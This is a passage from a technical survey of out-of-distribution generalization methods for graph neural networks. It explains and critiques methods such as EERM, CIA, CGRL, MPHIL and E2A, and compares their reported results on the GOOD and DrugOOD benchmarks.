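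The derivation also leaves out most of the graph by treating the averaged b as the averaged a plus noise. But b already contains averaged labels, which contain averages of a, so a is averaged three times on this route. The formula for R is exact only for nodes without neighbours. The conclusion about θ₂ still holds if every environment has the same graph and the same distribution of a, but it can fail when the graph differs between environments.

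### EERM: environments from edited edges

Wu and colleagues' method, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), creates K artificial environments from a single graph by changing its edges:

1. Each of K editors has a trainable score for every pair of nodes. For each node, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the editor samples a fixed number of partners.
2. If a sampled pair has an edge, the editor deletes it. Otherwise the editor adds one. Node features and labels stay the same.
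3. The current predictor's loss on each of the K edited graphs gives K numbers, and their variance is the editors' reward.
4. An edge is either present or absent, so the reward has no gradient with respect to the scores. EERM therefore uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that makes sampled edits more probable in proportion to the reward they earned.
5. After several updates of the editors, the predictor takes one gradient step to reduce the variance of the K losses plus β times their mean.

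The editors thus search for graphs on which the predictor's performance differs most, and the predictor learns to even out those differences.

Wu and colleagues prove that the mean term favours representations that are informative about the label, and the variance term those whose relation to the label is stable. A representation with both properties minimises the worst-case risk if the relation between the label and the rest of the ego-graph can change arbitrarily. These theorems concern real environments and do not show that edited graphs vary in the same way. In the two-feature example, the real environments differ in how noisy b is, and an edit affects that noise only by changing how many values the GNN averages.

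Editing edges can also make the correct, causal rule look unstable. Suppose a node has a = 1 and its two neighbours have a = 3 and a = 5. Apart from noise, the node's label is the average of all three values, 3. If an editor deletes the edge to the neighbour with a = 5, the average drops to 2 but the label stays at 3, so the causal rule makes an error of 1. The editors can produce such errors in some graphs and not in others, so the variance term penalises the rule.

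### Results with EERM

In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, EERM usually did better than ERM. When they trained on one network of Twitch users and tested on five others, EERM raised the area under the ROC curve by up to 7.0%. In detecting illicit payments on a series of Bitcoin transaction graphs, its F1 scores were on average about 10% higher. Both methods got worse after a dark market shut down, which could not have been predicted from the training data. On Facebook networks from different universities, EERM did better than ERM in eight of nine comparisons, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% on a two-class task.

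They also trained on computer science papers from before 2011 and tested on later ones, using two types of GNN. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| GNN and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ERM | 42.1 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| GPRGNN, ERM | 47.3 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 |

With GraphSAGE, EERM clearly helps only on the newest papers, and even there the gain is about the size of the standard deviations. With GPRGNN, it helps in all three periods, by 2.6 to 3.5 points.

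Later comparisons are less favourable for EERM. In *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it on the GOOD benchmark with GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. EERM scored below ERM on seven of the eight tests it completed, by up to 14 points. It ran out of memory on Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, for which an editor that scores every pair of papers would need about 29 billion scores.

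### Why IRM and V-REx can fail on graphs

In the two-feature example, the predictor averages the causal feature exactly once, as the true rule does. In practice, nobody knows how many rounds of averaging the true rule uses. Wang and colleagues show that this unknown depth causes problems for IRMv1 and V-REx even when the environments are real.

They start from a vector version of the problem:

Y = X₁ + n₁
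X₂ = Y + n₂ + ε,

where ε varies between environments. For a linear predictor θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂, they prove that both objectives can find the invariant solution, θ₂ = 0. In the graph version, X₁, X₂ and Y hold the values of all the nodes, and the matrix Ã carries out one round of averaging over each node and its neighbours:

Y = ÃᵏX₁ + n₁
X₂ = ÃᵐY + n₂ + ε.

The label depends on k rounds of averaging. The graph, and therefore Ã, may differ between environments. The GNN in the analysis has adjustable weights that determine s, the number of rounds it applies to X₁. The right solution therefore has θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and s = k.

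Suppose the GNN ignores the spurious feature, so that θ₂ = 0. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero only if

θ₁²·‖ÃˢX₁‖² − θ₁·(ÃᵏX₁)ᵀ(ÃˢX₁) = 0

in every environment. Apart from θ₁ = 0, which means always predicting zero, the solution is

θ₁ = (ÃᵏX₁)ᵀ(ÃˢX₁) / ‖ÃˢX₁‖².

If s = k, this equals 1 for every graph. Otherwise it usually depends on the graph. Suppose the label depends on two rounds of averaging, the GNN applies one, and the values of X₁ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In an environment where the nodes form isolated pairs, one round gives each node the pair's average and a second changes nothing, so θ₁ = 1. In an environment where they form a long ring, one round gives weights of 1/3 to three nodes and two rounds give weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 to five nodes, so θ₁ = 7/9. No nonzero θ₁ works for both graphs, so a GNN with the wrong depth can't satisfy the IRM condition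 with the causal feature alone, and the IRM penalty may push the GNN towards the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues conclude that IRMv1 and V-REx have several solutions on graphs, some with θ₂ ≠ 0, and that neither objective is enough to find the right depth. With a GCN, a standard GNN whose number of layers fixes the depth, the right solution may not be available.

But their proof has a gap. It fixes the depth at a wrong value and solves for points where the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ vanish. It then assumes that the derivatives with respect to the depth weights vanish there too. This does not follow, because changing the depth alters the predictions differently from rescaling them. For V-REx, the formal theorem also includes θ₂ = 0 among the solutions, while the last line of its proof rules it out. The equation above shows that a wrong depth makes the causal feature look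 unstable, but it remains open whether training would get stuck at that depth.

### CIA: aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues propose Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA), which adds a penalty on the squared distance between the representations of two nodes that have the same class but come from different environments. In their model, such nodes have the same causal pattern at depth k but different spurious features. A representation built from the causal feature at the right depth therefore minimises the distance, while one that uses the wrong depth or spurious features does not. CIGA's contrastive loss uses a similar idea for whole graphs.

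Wang and colleagues prove that CIA leads to the right solution in their model. But a representation that is the same for every node also has zero distance between nodes, and only the classification loss prevents it. On a synthetic dataset with four classes and a strong alignment penalty, CIA's accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing, after about 50 passes through the data. The representation had lost most of its spurious features, but also most of the differences between its invariant features.

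CIA needs environment labels. CIA-LRA (Localized Reweighting Alignment) replaces them with the labels of nearby nodes. It aligns only nodes of the same class that are within a few steps of each other, about two to six, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

r_diff / (d · r_same),

where d is the distance between the two nodes. The term r_same is the difference in their shares of same-class neighbours, and r_diff adds up the differences in their shares of neighbours from each other class. Wang and colleagues found that same-class neighbours mainly influence the invariant part of a representation and that other neighbours mainly influence the spurious part. Pairs with a large r_diff and a small r_same should therefore differ in their spurious features but not in their invariant ones.

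For example, suppose three nodes belong to class A and are two steps apart:

| Node | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Neighbours in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Nodes 1 and 2 have r_same = 0.1 and r_diff = 0.9, so their weight is 4.5 before rescaling. Nodes 1 and 3 have r_same = 0.4 and r_diff = 0.4, so their weight is 0.5. CIA-LRA also trains an extractor that gives each edge a soft weight, as in the methods for whole graphs.

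On GOOD, Wang and colleagues report these average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | GAT, covariate shift | GAT, concept shift | GCN, covariate shift | GCN, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| IRM | 57.6 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| V-REx | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| CIA | 59.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

IRM and V-REx perform about the same as ERM, as the theory suggests. CIA gains about one to two points over ERM, and CIA-LRA gains about two to five. The larger gains come mostly from small or synthetic graphs. With GAT under covariate shift, CIA-LRA improved on ERM by 10 points on CBAS, a synthetic graph whose node colours shift, and by 7 points on WebKB, a set of university web pages. On the much larger Arxiv network, the gain was only 0.3 points.

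CIA-LRA beats CIA without using environment labels, and part of the gain comes from the extractor. On the citation network Cora, removing the extractor lowered CIA-LRA's average accuracy from 65.4% to 63.4%, still two points above V-REx. Removing any one factor from the pair weights lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also combined CIA with EERM's edited graphs. On Cora, with environments based on node degree, replacing EERM's variance penalty with CIA's alignment penalty raised accuracy from 47.3% to 57.3%. CIA did better with the recorded environments than with the edited graphs, reaching 59.5%.

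### Inferring environments inside one graph

Other methods, such as CaNet (Causal Intervention for Network Data, 2024), assume that one graph already contains several hidden environments. *CGRL* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that CaNet attributes failures on new data to a hidden environment that influences both the graph and the labels. CaNet uses an estimator to assign nodes to "pseudo-environments", which it then uses to correct for this influence.

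The usual correction is backdoor adjustment. An ordinary classifier learns

P(y | G) = Σₑ P(y | G, e)·P(e | G),

in which the input G also serves as a clue to the environment. The adjustment replaces P(e | G) with the overall frequency P(e). Suppose a certain kind of ego-graph has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, and 80% of such ego-graphs come from the first. The ordinary prediction is 0.78. If the environments are equally common overall, the adjusted one is 0.6. The adjustment removes the clue, but 0.6 is still an average over the known environments. If the environment acts on the label directly, as it does in the causal graph of Lu and colleagues, a new environment may have quite a different probability.

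*Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies heterophilic graphs, where neighbours tend to have different labels. Many GNNs do poorly on them because message passing mixes features from different classes. The share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node also varies across the graph and can differ between training and test nodes.

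Edge editing may not reproduce this variation. Suppose a node has ten neighbours and five share its label. If an editor deletes four of the node's edges at random, on average three of the remaining six neighbours share its label, so the average proportion is still one half. Yang and colleagues found that EERM sometimes did worse than V-REx with randomly assigned environments.

HEI leaves the edges unchanged and infers environments from each node's neighbourhood. Many neighbours have no known label, so HEI can't compute the share of neighbours with the same label as the node. Instead, it uses the average similarity between the node's features and those of its neighbours. It infers environments from this average in the same way as ZIN, so it depends on ZIN's conditions. Similarity to neighbours must not add information about the label once the invariant features are known, which is doubtful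 if nodes in some classes connect to similar nodes more often than nodes in other classes do.

HEI improved on ERM by 0.7 to 4.3 points on six heterophilic graphs with two types of neural network, but most of the accuracy gap between nodes with different neighbourhoods remained. On a large graph of Twitch users, ERM with the neural network LINKX was 85.5% accurate on the half of the test nodes with the most same-label neighbours and 46.4% accurate on the other half. HEI left the first figure unchanged and raised the second to 49.2%.

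### Causal guidance

The CGRL method of Lu and colleagues does not construct environments. They noticed that under a distribution shift, mutual information between node representations and labels fluctuates during training, which they attribute to a mixture of class-specific structure and interference from other classes.

CGRL processes each node through several parallel branches, each with its own weights, and learns how much each branch should contribute to that node. Its loss has four parts:

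- the ordinary classification loss;
- a penalty on the distance between nodes of the same class;
- a penalty on nodes of different classes that are closer than a set margin;
- a term that reconstructs the ego-graph from the learned representation.

The two penalties resemble CIA's alignment plus a term that pushes classes apart, but they don't compare environments. A shortcut shared by most nodes of a class would satisfy both penalties, so they can't remove it on their own.

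Lu and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. The table gives accuracies in per cent for GCN. For Cora and Pubmed, they followed CaNet's procedure to generate synthetic node features that shift between domains. The last column uses GOOD's version of Cora, with environments based on the words in the papers.

| Method | Cora, synthetic features | Pubmed, synthetic features | Arxiv, 2018–2020 | GOOD-Cora, covariate shift |
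|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 | 81.4 | 45.8 | 64.8 |
| EERM | 83.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 62.0 |
| CaNet | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| CIA-LRA | 97.4 | 90.0 | out of memory | 66.0 |
| CGRL | 99.1 | 96.9 | 59.5 | 69.0 |

CaNet's lead over ERM depends heavily on the test. It leads by 22 points on Cora with synthetic features but has no lead on GOOD's version of Cora. The type of GNN also matters, since ERM reaches 91.1% on the synthetic version with GAT instead of GCN. CGRL is ahead in all four columns, but on CBAS under concept shift it scores 85.3%, below CIA-LRA's 94.5%. CGRL can run on Arxiv because it compares each node with the centre of its class and a few random nodes from other classes instead of with every other node.

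The fluctuations in mutual information that motivated CGRL predict accuracy poorly. On Twitch with GCN, CGRL's mutual information fluctuated about seven times as much as that of Deep Coral, a method that matches feature statistics across domains. CGRL still predicted better on all three test networks. Lu and colleagues note that a weak representation can also be stable, so they report the amount of mutual information as well as its fluctuation.

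### Graphs that change over time

A dynamic graph is a series of snapshots, such as a co-authorship network recorded each year. The task may be to predict a node's label or which edges will form next. Both the invariant subgraph and the shortcuts can change between snapshots.

*Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the extractor approach to this setting with a method called DyCIL. DyCIL scores the edges in each snapshot using node features, the number of neighbours and the time, and keeps a fixed share of the edges as the causal subgraph. One attention mechanism then combines information from each node's neighbours within a snapshot, and another combines the node's information across snapshots.

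DyCIL creates environments by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the discarded part of the graph and drawing samples from it. It combines these samples with the causal part and penalises the variance of the losses, as DIR does. DIR can reuse only discarded parts from the training data, whereas DyCIL can also sample points between them. Neither method can vary a shortcut that the extractor keeps in the causal part.

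Zhang and colleagues tested DyCIL on a synthetic dataset where a changing house motif determines each node's label. Its accuracy on the last three snapshots was 82.7%, 81.1% and 79.0%. The accuracy of SILD, the best earlier method, fell from 77.9% to 66.7% over the same snapshots, while IRM and V-REx stayed between 50% and 53%. During training, the subgraphs DyCIL selected contained a growing share of the house motifs, and its accuracy rose too.

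The gains on real data were smaller. On a citation network, DyCIL was about 1.4 points more accurate than SILD in each of three test years. When predicting future co-authorships in a new research field, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 86.5, compared with 85.3 for the best earlier method and about 76 for IRM and V-REx. Without the change of field, it reached 95.0. EERM ran out of memory on four of the five datasets.

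## How the methods perform on benchmarks

Researchers test most graph methods on two collections of datasets, GOOD and DrugOOD. In both, the test graphs differ from the training graphs in one recorded attribute, such as size. The same method often gets quite different scores on the same dataset in different papers, which makes the methods harder to compare.

### How GOOD and DrugOOD are built

Gui and colleagues' GOOD benchmark contains synthetic graphs, images, sentences and molecules. In GOOD-Motif, either the base or the size of the graphs changes. When the base changes, the validation graphs have star bases and the test graphs have paths, neither of which occurs in training. When the size changes, the validation graphs are larger than the training graphs, and the test graphs are larger still. GOOD-CMNIST turns handwritten digits into graphs of image patches, and its test digits have new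 colours. GOOD-HIV splits molecules by scaffold or size.

DrugOOD takes its molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity. It has separate datasets for different measures of activity, such as IC50 (the concentration that halves the target's activity) and EC50 (the concentration that produces half the maximum effect). Each dataset comes with three splits, by assay, scaffold and size.

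Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, list the numbers of graphs, some of which are:

| Dataset | Attribute that changes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif | base or size | 18,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| GOOD-CMNIST | colour | 42,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| GOOD-HIV | scaffold | 24,682 | 4,133 | 4,108 |
| DrugOOD, IC50 | assay | 34,953 | 19,475 | 19,463 |
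| DrugOOD, EC50 | assay | 4,978 | 2,761 | 2,725 |
| DrugOOD, EC50 | scaffold | 2,743 | 2,723 | 2,762 |

The score is accuracy for Motif and CMNIST, where guessing gives about 33% and 10% respectively. For molecules it is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one.

Splitting training data by a recorded attribute does not always produce useful environments. Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* that the DrugOOD training data contain thousands of assays with few molecules each, and that nearly every molecule has its own scaffold. Using either assays or scaffolds as environments would leave IRM with very little data in each one.

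### Seventeen methods under one protocol

Shen and colleagues compared their own method, MPHIL, with sixteen others. They used GIN as the GNN, chose each model by its validation score and reported means and standard deviations over five runs. These are their results on GOOD, in per cent:

| Method | Motif, base | Motif, size | CMNIST, colour | HIV, scaffold | HIV, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
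| ERM | 60.9 ± 2.1 | 46.6 ± 7.1 | 26.6 ± 2.4 | 69.6 ± 2.4 | 59.2 ± 2.3 |
| IRM | 64.9 ± 4.9 | 54.5 ± 3.3 | 29.6 ± 2.1 | 70.2 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 1.6 |
| V-REx | 61.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 9.4 | 27.1 ± 2.9 | 69.3 ± 3.5 | 58.5 ± 2.3 |
| DIR | 64.4 ± 2.0 | 43.1 ± 2.8 | 22.5 ± 2.6 | 68.4 ± 2.5 | 57.7 ± 3.8 |
| GREA | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 47.4 ± 3.8 | 22.1 ± 5.1 | 72.0 ± 2.9 | 60.1 ± 1.1 |
| GIL | 65.3 ± 3.0 | 54.7 ± 2.1 | 31.8 ± 4.2 | 68.6 ± 2.1 | 61.0 ± 2.9 |
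| DisC | 65.1 ± 5.1 | 42.2 ± 4.2 | 23.5 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 7.3 | 49.3 ± 3.8 |
| GSAT | 62.3 ± 8.8 | 50.0 ± 5.7 | 35.0 ± 2.8 | 70.1 ± 1.8 | 60.7 ± 2.4 |
| CIGA | 67.8 ± 2.4 | 51.9 ± 5.2 | 25.1 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 2.0 | 61.8 ± 1.7 |
| GALA | 73.0 ± 4.3 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 40.6 ± 2.1 | 71.2 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.7 |
| EQuAD | 75.5 ± 4.4 | 55.1 ± 2.9 | 40.3 ± 4.0 | 71.5 ± 0.7 | 64.1 ± 1.1 |
| MPHIL | 76.2 ± 4.9 | 58.4 ± 3.2 | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 73.9 ± 1.8 | 66.8 ± 1.1 |

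GALA, EQuAD and MPHIL score highest on new bases, new colours and HIV molecules of new sizes. DIR and DisC score below ERM in four of the five columns. On larger Motif graphs, IRM and V-REx, which were not designed for graphs, do better than DIR, GREA, GSAT and CIGA.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. V-REx leads ERM by 9.2 points on larger Motif graphs, but the results vary widely across only five runs, so the standard error of that difference is 5.3 points. GREA's lead of 2.4 points on HIV scaffolds has a standard error of 1.7.

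The tables also contain inconsistencies. GALA has two rows in the detailed results, with an accuracy on larger Motif graphs of 45.4 ± 5.8% in one and 60.8 ± 0.5% in the other. The first would put it below ERM, while the second is the best result in that column. The table above uses the second, which also appears in the main text. MPHIL's own score on HIV scaffolds is 74.7 in the main text but 73.9 in the detailed results.

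On DrugOOD, Shen and colleagues report:

| Method | IC50, assay | IC50, scaffold | IC50, size | EC50, assay | EC50, scaffold | EC50, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.6 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.3 | 65.3 ± 2.4 | 65.0 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 67.2 ± 0.6 | 67.6 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 2.7 | 63.9 ± 1.4 | 59.2 ± 0.8 |
| GREA | 70.2 ± 1.2 | 67.2 ± 0.8 | 66.1 ± 0.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 65.8 ± 1.4 | 61.1 ± 0.5 |
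| CIGA | 71.9 ± 1.4 | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 69.2 ± 5.8 | 67.3 ± 1.4 | 65.6 ± 0.8 |
| GALA | 70.6 ± 2.6 | 66.4 ± 0.9 | 66.5 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 2.2 | 67.0 ± 0.8 | 63.7 ± 1.2 |
| EQuAD | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 0.3 | 77.6 ± 0.6 | 65.7 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 0.7 |
| MPHIL | 73.0 ± 1.2 | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 68.3 ± 0.6 | 68.1 ± 0.6 |

Apart from EC50 with new assays, no method gains more than about four points over ERM.

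### How MPHIL works

MPHIL computes node vectors with one GNN and uses a second to give every coordinate of each vector a weight between 0 and 1, rather than cutting out a subgraph. It then averages the weighted vectors, passes the result through a small network and scales it to length 1, so every graph becomes a point on a sphere.

Each class has several reference points on this sphere, called prototypes, which are updated as a moving average of the training graphs in that class. A graph's score for a class depends roughly on exp(similarity/τ), where the similarity is to the best-matching prototype of that class. If the similarity to the nearest "house" prototype is 0.9 and to the nearest "cycle" prototype 0.5, then with τ = 0.1 and equal weights the probability of "house" is 0.98. Besides the classification loss, one loss pulls graphs towards the prototypes of their class, and another pushes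 the prototypes of different classes apart.

Shen and colleagues derive this from the objective −I(Y; z) + β·I(z; E), where z is the graph's vector and E the environment. The second term should remove information about the environment. To avoid needing E, they write it as

I(z; E) = I(z; E, μ) − I(z; μ | E),

where μ is the prototype, and drop the first term on the right. That term can't be negative, so what remains is a lower bound, and lowering a lower bound need not lower I(z; E) itself. The final loss rewards similarity to a class prototype, which a shortcut shared by most of the class would also provide. When Shen and colleagues inspected the prototypes, those of one class corresponded to different environments, which suggests that the vectors still contain information about the environment.

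Having several prototypes per class matters more to MPHIL's scores than weighting the node vectors. With one prototype per class, MPHIL scores 20.6% on CMNIST, 62.1 on HIV scaffolds and 57.6 on IC50 sizes, below ERM on all three. Without the second GNN, it scores 34.9%, 66.7 and 63.7, which is still above ERM on CMNIST.

### Synthetic graphs and molecules

In GOOD-Motif, researchers can check whether a method found the motif. For molecules, they assume that an invariant subgraph exists and can usually judge a method only by its accuracy.

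A method can be accurate on GOOD-Motif without finding the motif. IDG, the method of Qiu and colleagues that maximises the length of the subgraph's vector, is 73.2 ± 3.2% accurate on larger graphs, compared with 53.5 ± 4.1% for ERM in the same experiments. Yet the subgraph it selects contains only 30% of the motif's edges, and only 34% of the selected edges belong to the motif. IDG classifies 93.7% of edges correctly, but motif edges are so rare in these graphs that selecting no edges would score about as well.

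Gains are also smaller on molecules. The best method in Shen and colleagues' comparison beats ERM by 14 to 15 points on each Motif and CMNIST test. The largest gains are 4 and 8 points on HIV, and between 1.6 and 3.3 points on five of the six DrugOOD tests. In Qiu and colleagues' newer experiments, IDG reaches 73.2 ± 0.7 on HIV scaffolds and 67.4 ± 2.3 on HIV sizes, about the same as MPHIL. LIRS, which removes spurious features learned by self-supervision, reaches 72.8 ± 1.6 and 66.6 ± 1.4.

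Chen and colleagues compare GALA with an "oracle", a network trained on data without the shift. On their graph version of Colored MNIST, GALA matches the oracle, with 68.9% against 67.8%. On six DrugOOD datasets, however, it closes only 5% to 20% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. For EC50 with new scaffolds, for example, ERM scores 64.6, GALA 66.3 and the oracle 82.7.

Invariance may not be able to close the whole performance gap. If the training data include molecules similar to each test molecule, a network can use those similarities to predict well. It loses that help when the test molecules have new scaffolds, whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

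### The same test in different papers

The graph version of Colored MNIST used for CIGA and GALA is a different dataset from GOOD-CMNIST. It has two classes, and colour matches the label 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the validation and test data. These are the test accuracies of four methods in the two sets of experiments:

| Method | CIGA experiments | GALA experiments |
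|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.0 ± 5.5 | 21.6 ± 5.4 |
| IRM | 31.6 ± 9.5 | 20.3 ± 3.1 |
| V-REx | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 30.7 ± 11.8 |
| IB-IRM | 39.9 ± 10.5 | 23.6 ± 8.0 |

V-REx scores far below IRM in the CIGA experiments and well above it in the GALA experiments. A classifier that uses only colour gets 10%, one that always predicts the same class gets about 50%, and one that uses only shape gets 75%. V-REx's score in the CIGA experiments therefore shows that it relied almost entirely on colour. Its 30.7% in the GALA experiments doesn't show that it learned shape, because using colour less consistently would also raise the score towards 50%.

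Much of the set-up was the same in both sets of experiments. Each used five runs and 40,000 training graphs, split at random into two equal environments. Each also chose the penalty weight that gave IRM the best validation score and reused it for the other objectives, including V-REx. Since random halves give IRM and V-REx little to learn from, small details of training can decide the result.

Several of those details changed. The CIGA experiments used GCN, batches of 32 graphs and 5 initial passes through the data, or 6,250 updates. The GALA experiments used GIN, batches of 256 and 20 initial passes, or about 3,100 updates. Fewer updates may have left the network less dependent on colour, which would fit the higher scores of ERM and V-REx, but the scores of IRM and IB-IRM fell. Neither set of experiments varied these settings one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

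The ERM baseline itself can be unstable. For EC50 with new assays, Chen and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used the same numbers of training, validation and test molecules:

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4 ± 1.6 | 65.3 ± 2.4 |
| IRM | 77.1 ± 2.6 | 67.8 ± 2.7 |
| CIGA | 75.0 ± 2.5 | 69.2 ± 5.8 |
| GALA | 77.6 ± 2.9 | 77.2 ± 2.2 |

GALA's score is almost the same in both, but its lead over ERM is 1.1 points in the first and 12.0 in the second. The one large gain on DrugOOD therefore depends on which ERM result is right. Chen and colleagues used a four-layer GIN with vectors of length 128, while Shen and colleagues used three layers and vectors of length 300. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain why ERM's score differs by 11 points while GALA's barely changes.

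On both HIV tests, Shen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues report the same means and standard deviations, to two decimal places, for ERM, IRM, V-REx, DIR and Deep Coral, although one group reports five runs and the other three. These figures almost certainly have a common source, so they don't count as independent confirmation. But EQuAD scores 75.5% in one paper and 67.1% in the other on new Motif bases, and 40.3% and 49.0% on CMNIST.

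### Tuning and validation data

New methods often get more tuning than the methods they are compared with. For GALA, Chen and colleagues tried seven penalty weights, two types of assistant model and two ways of forming pairs, or 28 combinations before counting other choices. GREA and GSAT each had one penalty weight. Shen and colleagues searched up to 108 combinations for MPHIL on molecules. They say in one place that all the other methods used the best settings from their original papers, and in another that they searched for settings for the graph methods.

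Validation data can also reveal how the test data will differ from the training data, as the reversed colours do in the graph version of Colored MNIST. GOOD-Motif reveals less because its validation graphs have star bases and its test graphs have path bases, but selecting models on the validation graphs still favours those that cope with unfamiliar bases. Users without shifted validation data should expect lower scores than those in these tables.

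### E2A: training for stability

Two methods from 2026 don't look for an invariant subgraph at all. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, start from the observation that GNNs misclassify some test graphs whose vectors are very close to those of training graphs. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from other areas of deep learning, looks for parameters w whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

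minimise max L(w + δ) over w, with the maximum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Their method, E2A, applies the idea to the classifier's inputs instead of its parameters. The "local robust radius" is the size of the largest change to an input that leaves the prediction the same. It is approximately the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Qiu and colleagues observed that this radius shrinks during training, while test accuracy peaks and then falls.

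The radius is expensive to compute, so E2A uses the energy of the class scores Sᵢ,

E = −log Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ),

which is high when no class has a high score. E2A first trains a GNN with ERM and a generator that imitates its graph vectors for each class. It then moves generated vectors step by step towards higher energy, to imitate unfamiliar graphs. Finally, it fine-tunes the GNN and the classifier to give these vectors the right label and an energy close to that of real training graphs.

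Qiu and colleagues' theorem that energy falls as the radius grows can't hold for every classifier. Adding 10 to all the class scores around one input lowers the energy there by 10 but leaves the predictions, the margin and the radius unchanged. The theorem therefore needs a further restriction on the scores.

E2A still performs well. Its largest reported gains over ERM are 24.5 points on larger Motif graphs and 12.7 points on EC50 with new assays, which implies scores of about 78.0 and 80.1. IDG, from the same research group, scores 73.2 and 80.5 on these tests, but the E2A comparison does not include it. The EC50 gain is again relative to a low ERM score, 67.4, and would be under four points against the ERM score of 76.4 in the GALA experiments.

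E2A cannot distinguish a motif from a base, since its generated vectors reproduce whatever mixture the ERM network has learned. Its success on GOOD-Motif is less surprising because the training data in these splits contain no strong shortcut from base to label. The test graphs have new bases or sizes, so a network can improve by becoming less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, without removing any spurious correlation.

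### SCARCE: learning without class labels

Yao and colleagues' SCARCE learns graph vectors without class labels. It trains an encoder to compress each graph into a vector from which a decoder can reconstruct the graph, so the vector has to record both the motif and the base. A second network is trained to predict the environment from the vector, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction uncertain. If no environments exist, SCARCE clusters the training graphs. Finally, a linear classifier is trained on the finished vectors using class labels.

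Yao and colleagues show that the method shrinks the directions that distinguish environments without erasing them. Suppose training multiplies such a direction by ε = 0.5. The classifier then needs twice the weight to use it as much as before. A squared penalty on that weight becomes four times as large, or 1/ε² times as large in general. A classifier without a penalty would double the weight and undo the change. The method also does harm if the environment and the cause of the label lie in the same direction, as molecule size and solubility might.

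On GOOD-Motif with changed pairings of base and motif, SCARCE is 69.6 ± 2.2% accurate. Its encoder without the environment step reaches 65.9 ± 2.0%, and RGCL, another method that learns without labels, reaches 70.1 ± 6.5%. ERM, which uses the labels, reaches 53.0 ± 8.5%. Gui and colleagues measured 81.4% for ERM under the same kind of shift, which is higher than the accuracy of any method in this comparison. In a separate experiment by Yao and colleagues, ERM with GIN rose to 73.0% during training.

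That experiment also tested how much an ordinary network had already learned. Yao and colleagues froze an ERM network after ten passes, when its accuracy was about 35%, and retrained only the last layer on data in which base and label were unrelated. This raised accuracy to 87.5%. The same step gave 90.7% with an encoder that had not been trained on labels. Both networks had therefore captured the motif, but ERM's last layer had given it too little weight. This retraining requires knowing the base of each graph, which most graph methods are designed to work without.

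On DrugOOD, Yao and colleagues trained the final classifier with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. SCARCE averaged 65.3, 66.3 and 66.6 respectively over the six EC50 and IC50 tests, ahead of the best other label-free method by 4.1, 3.7 and 2.7 points. The encoder alone averaged 59.3 with 20% of the labels, so the environment step accounts for most of the gain. In Shen and colleagues' results, which use all the labels, ERM averages 66.6 and MPHIL 70.7. The protocols differ too much to rank the methods, but SCARCE scores in the same range with a fifth of the labels.
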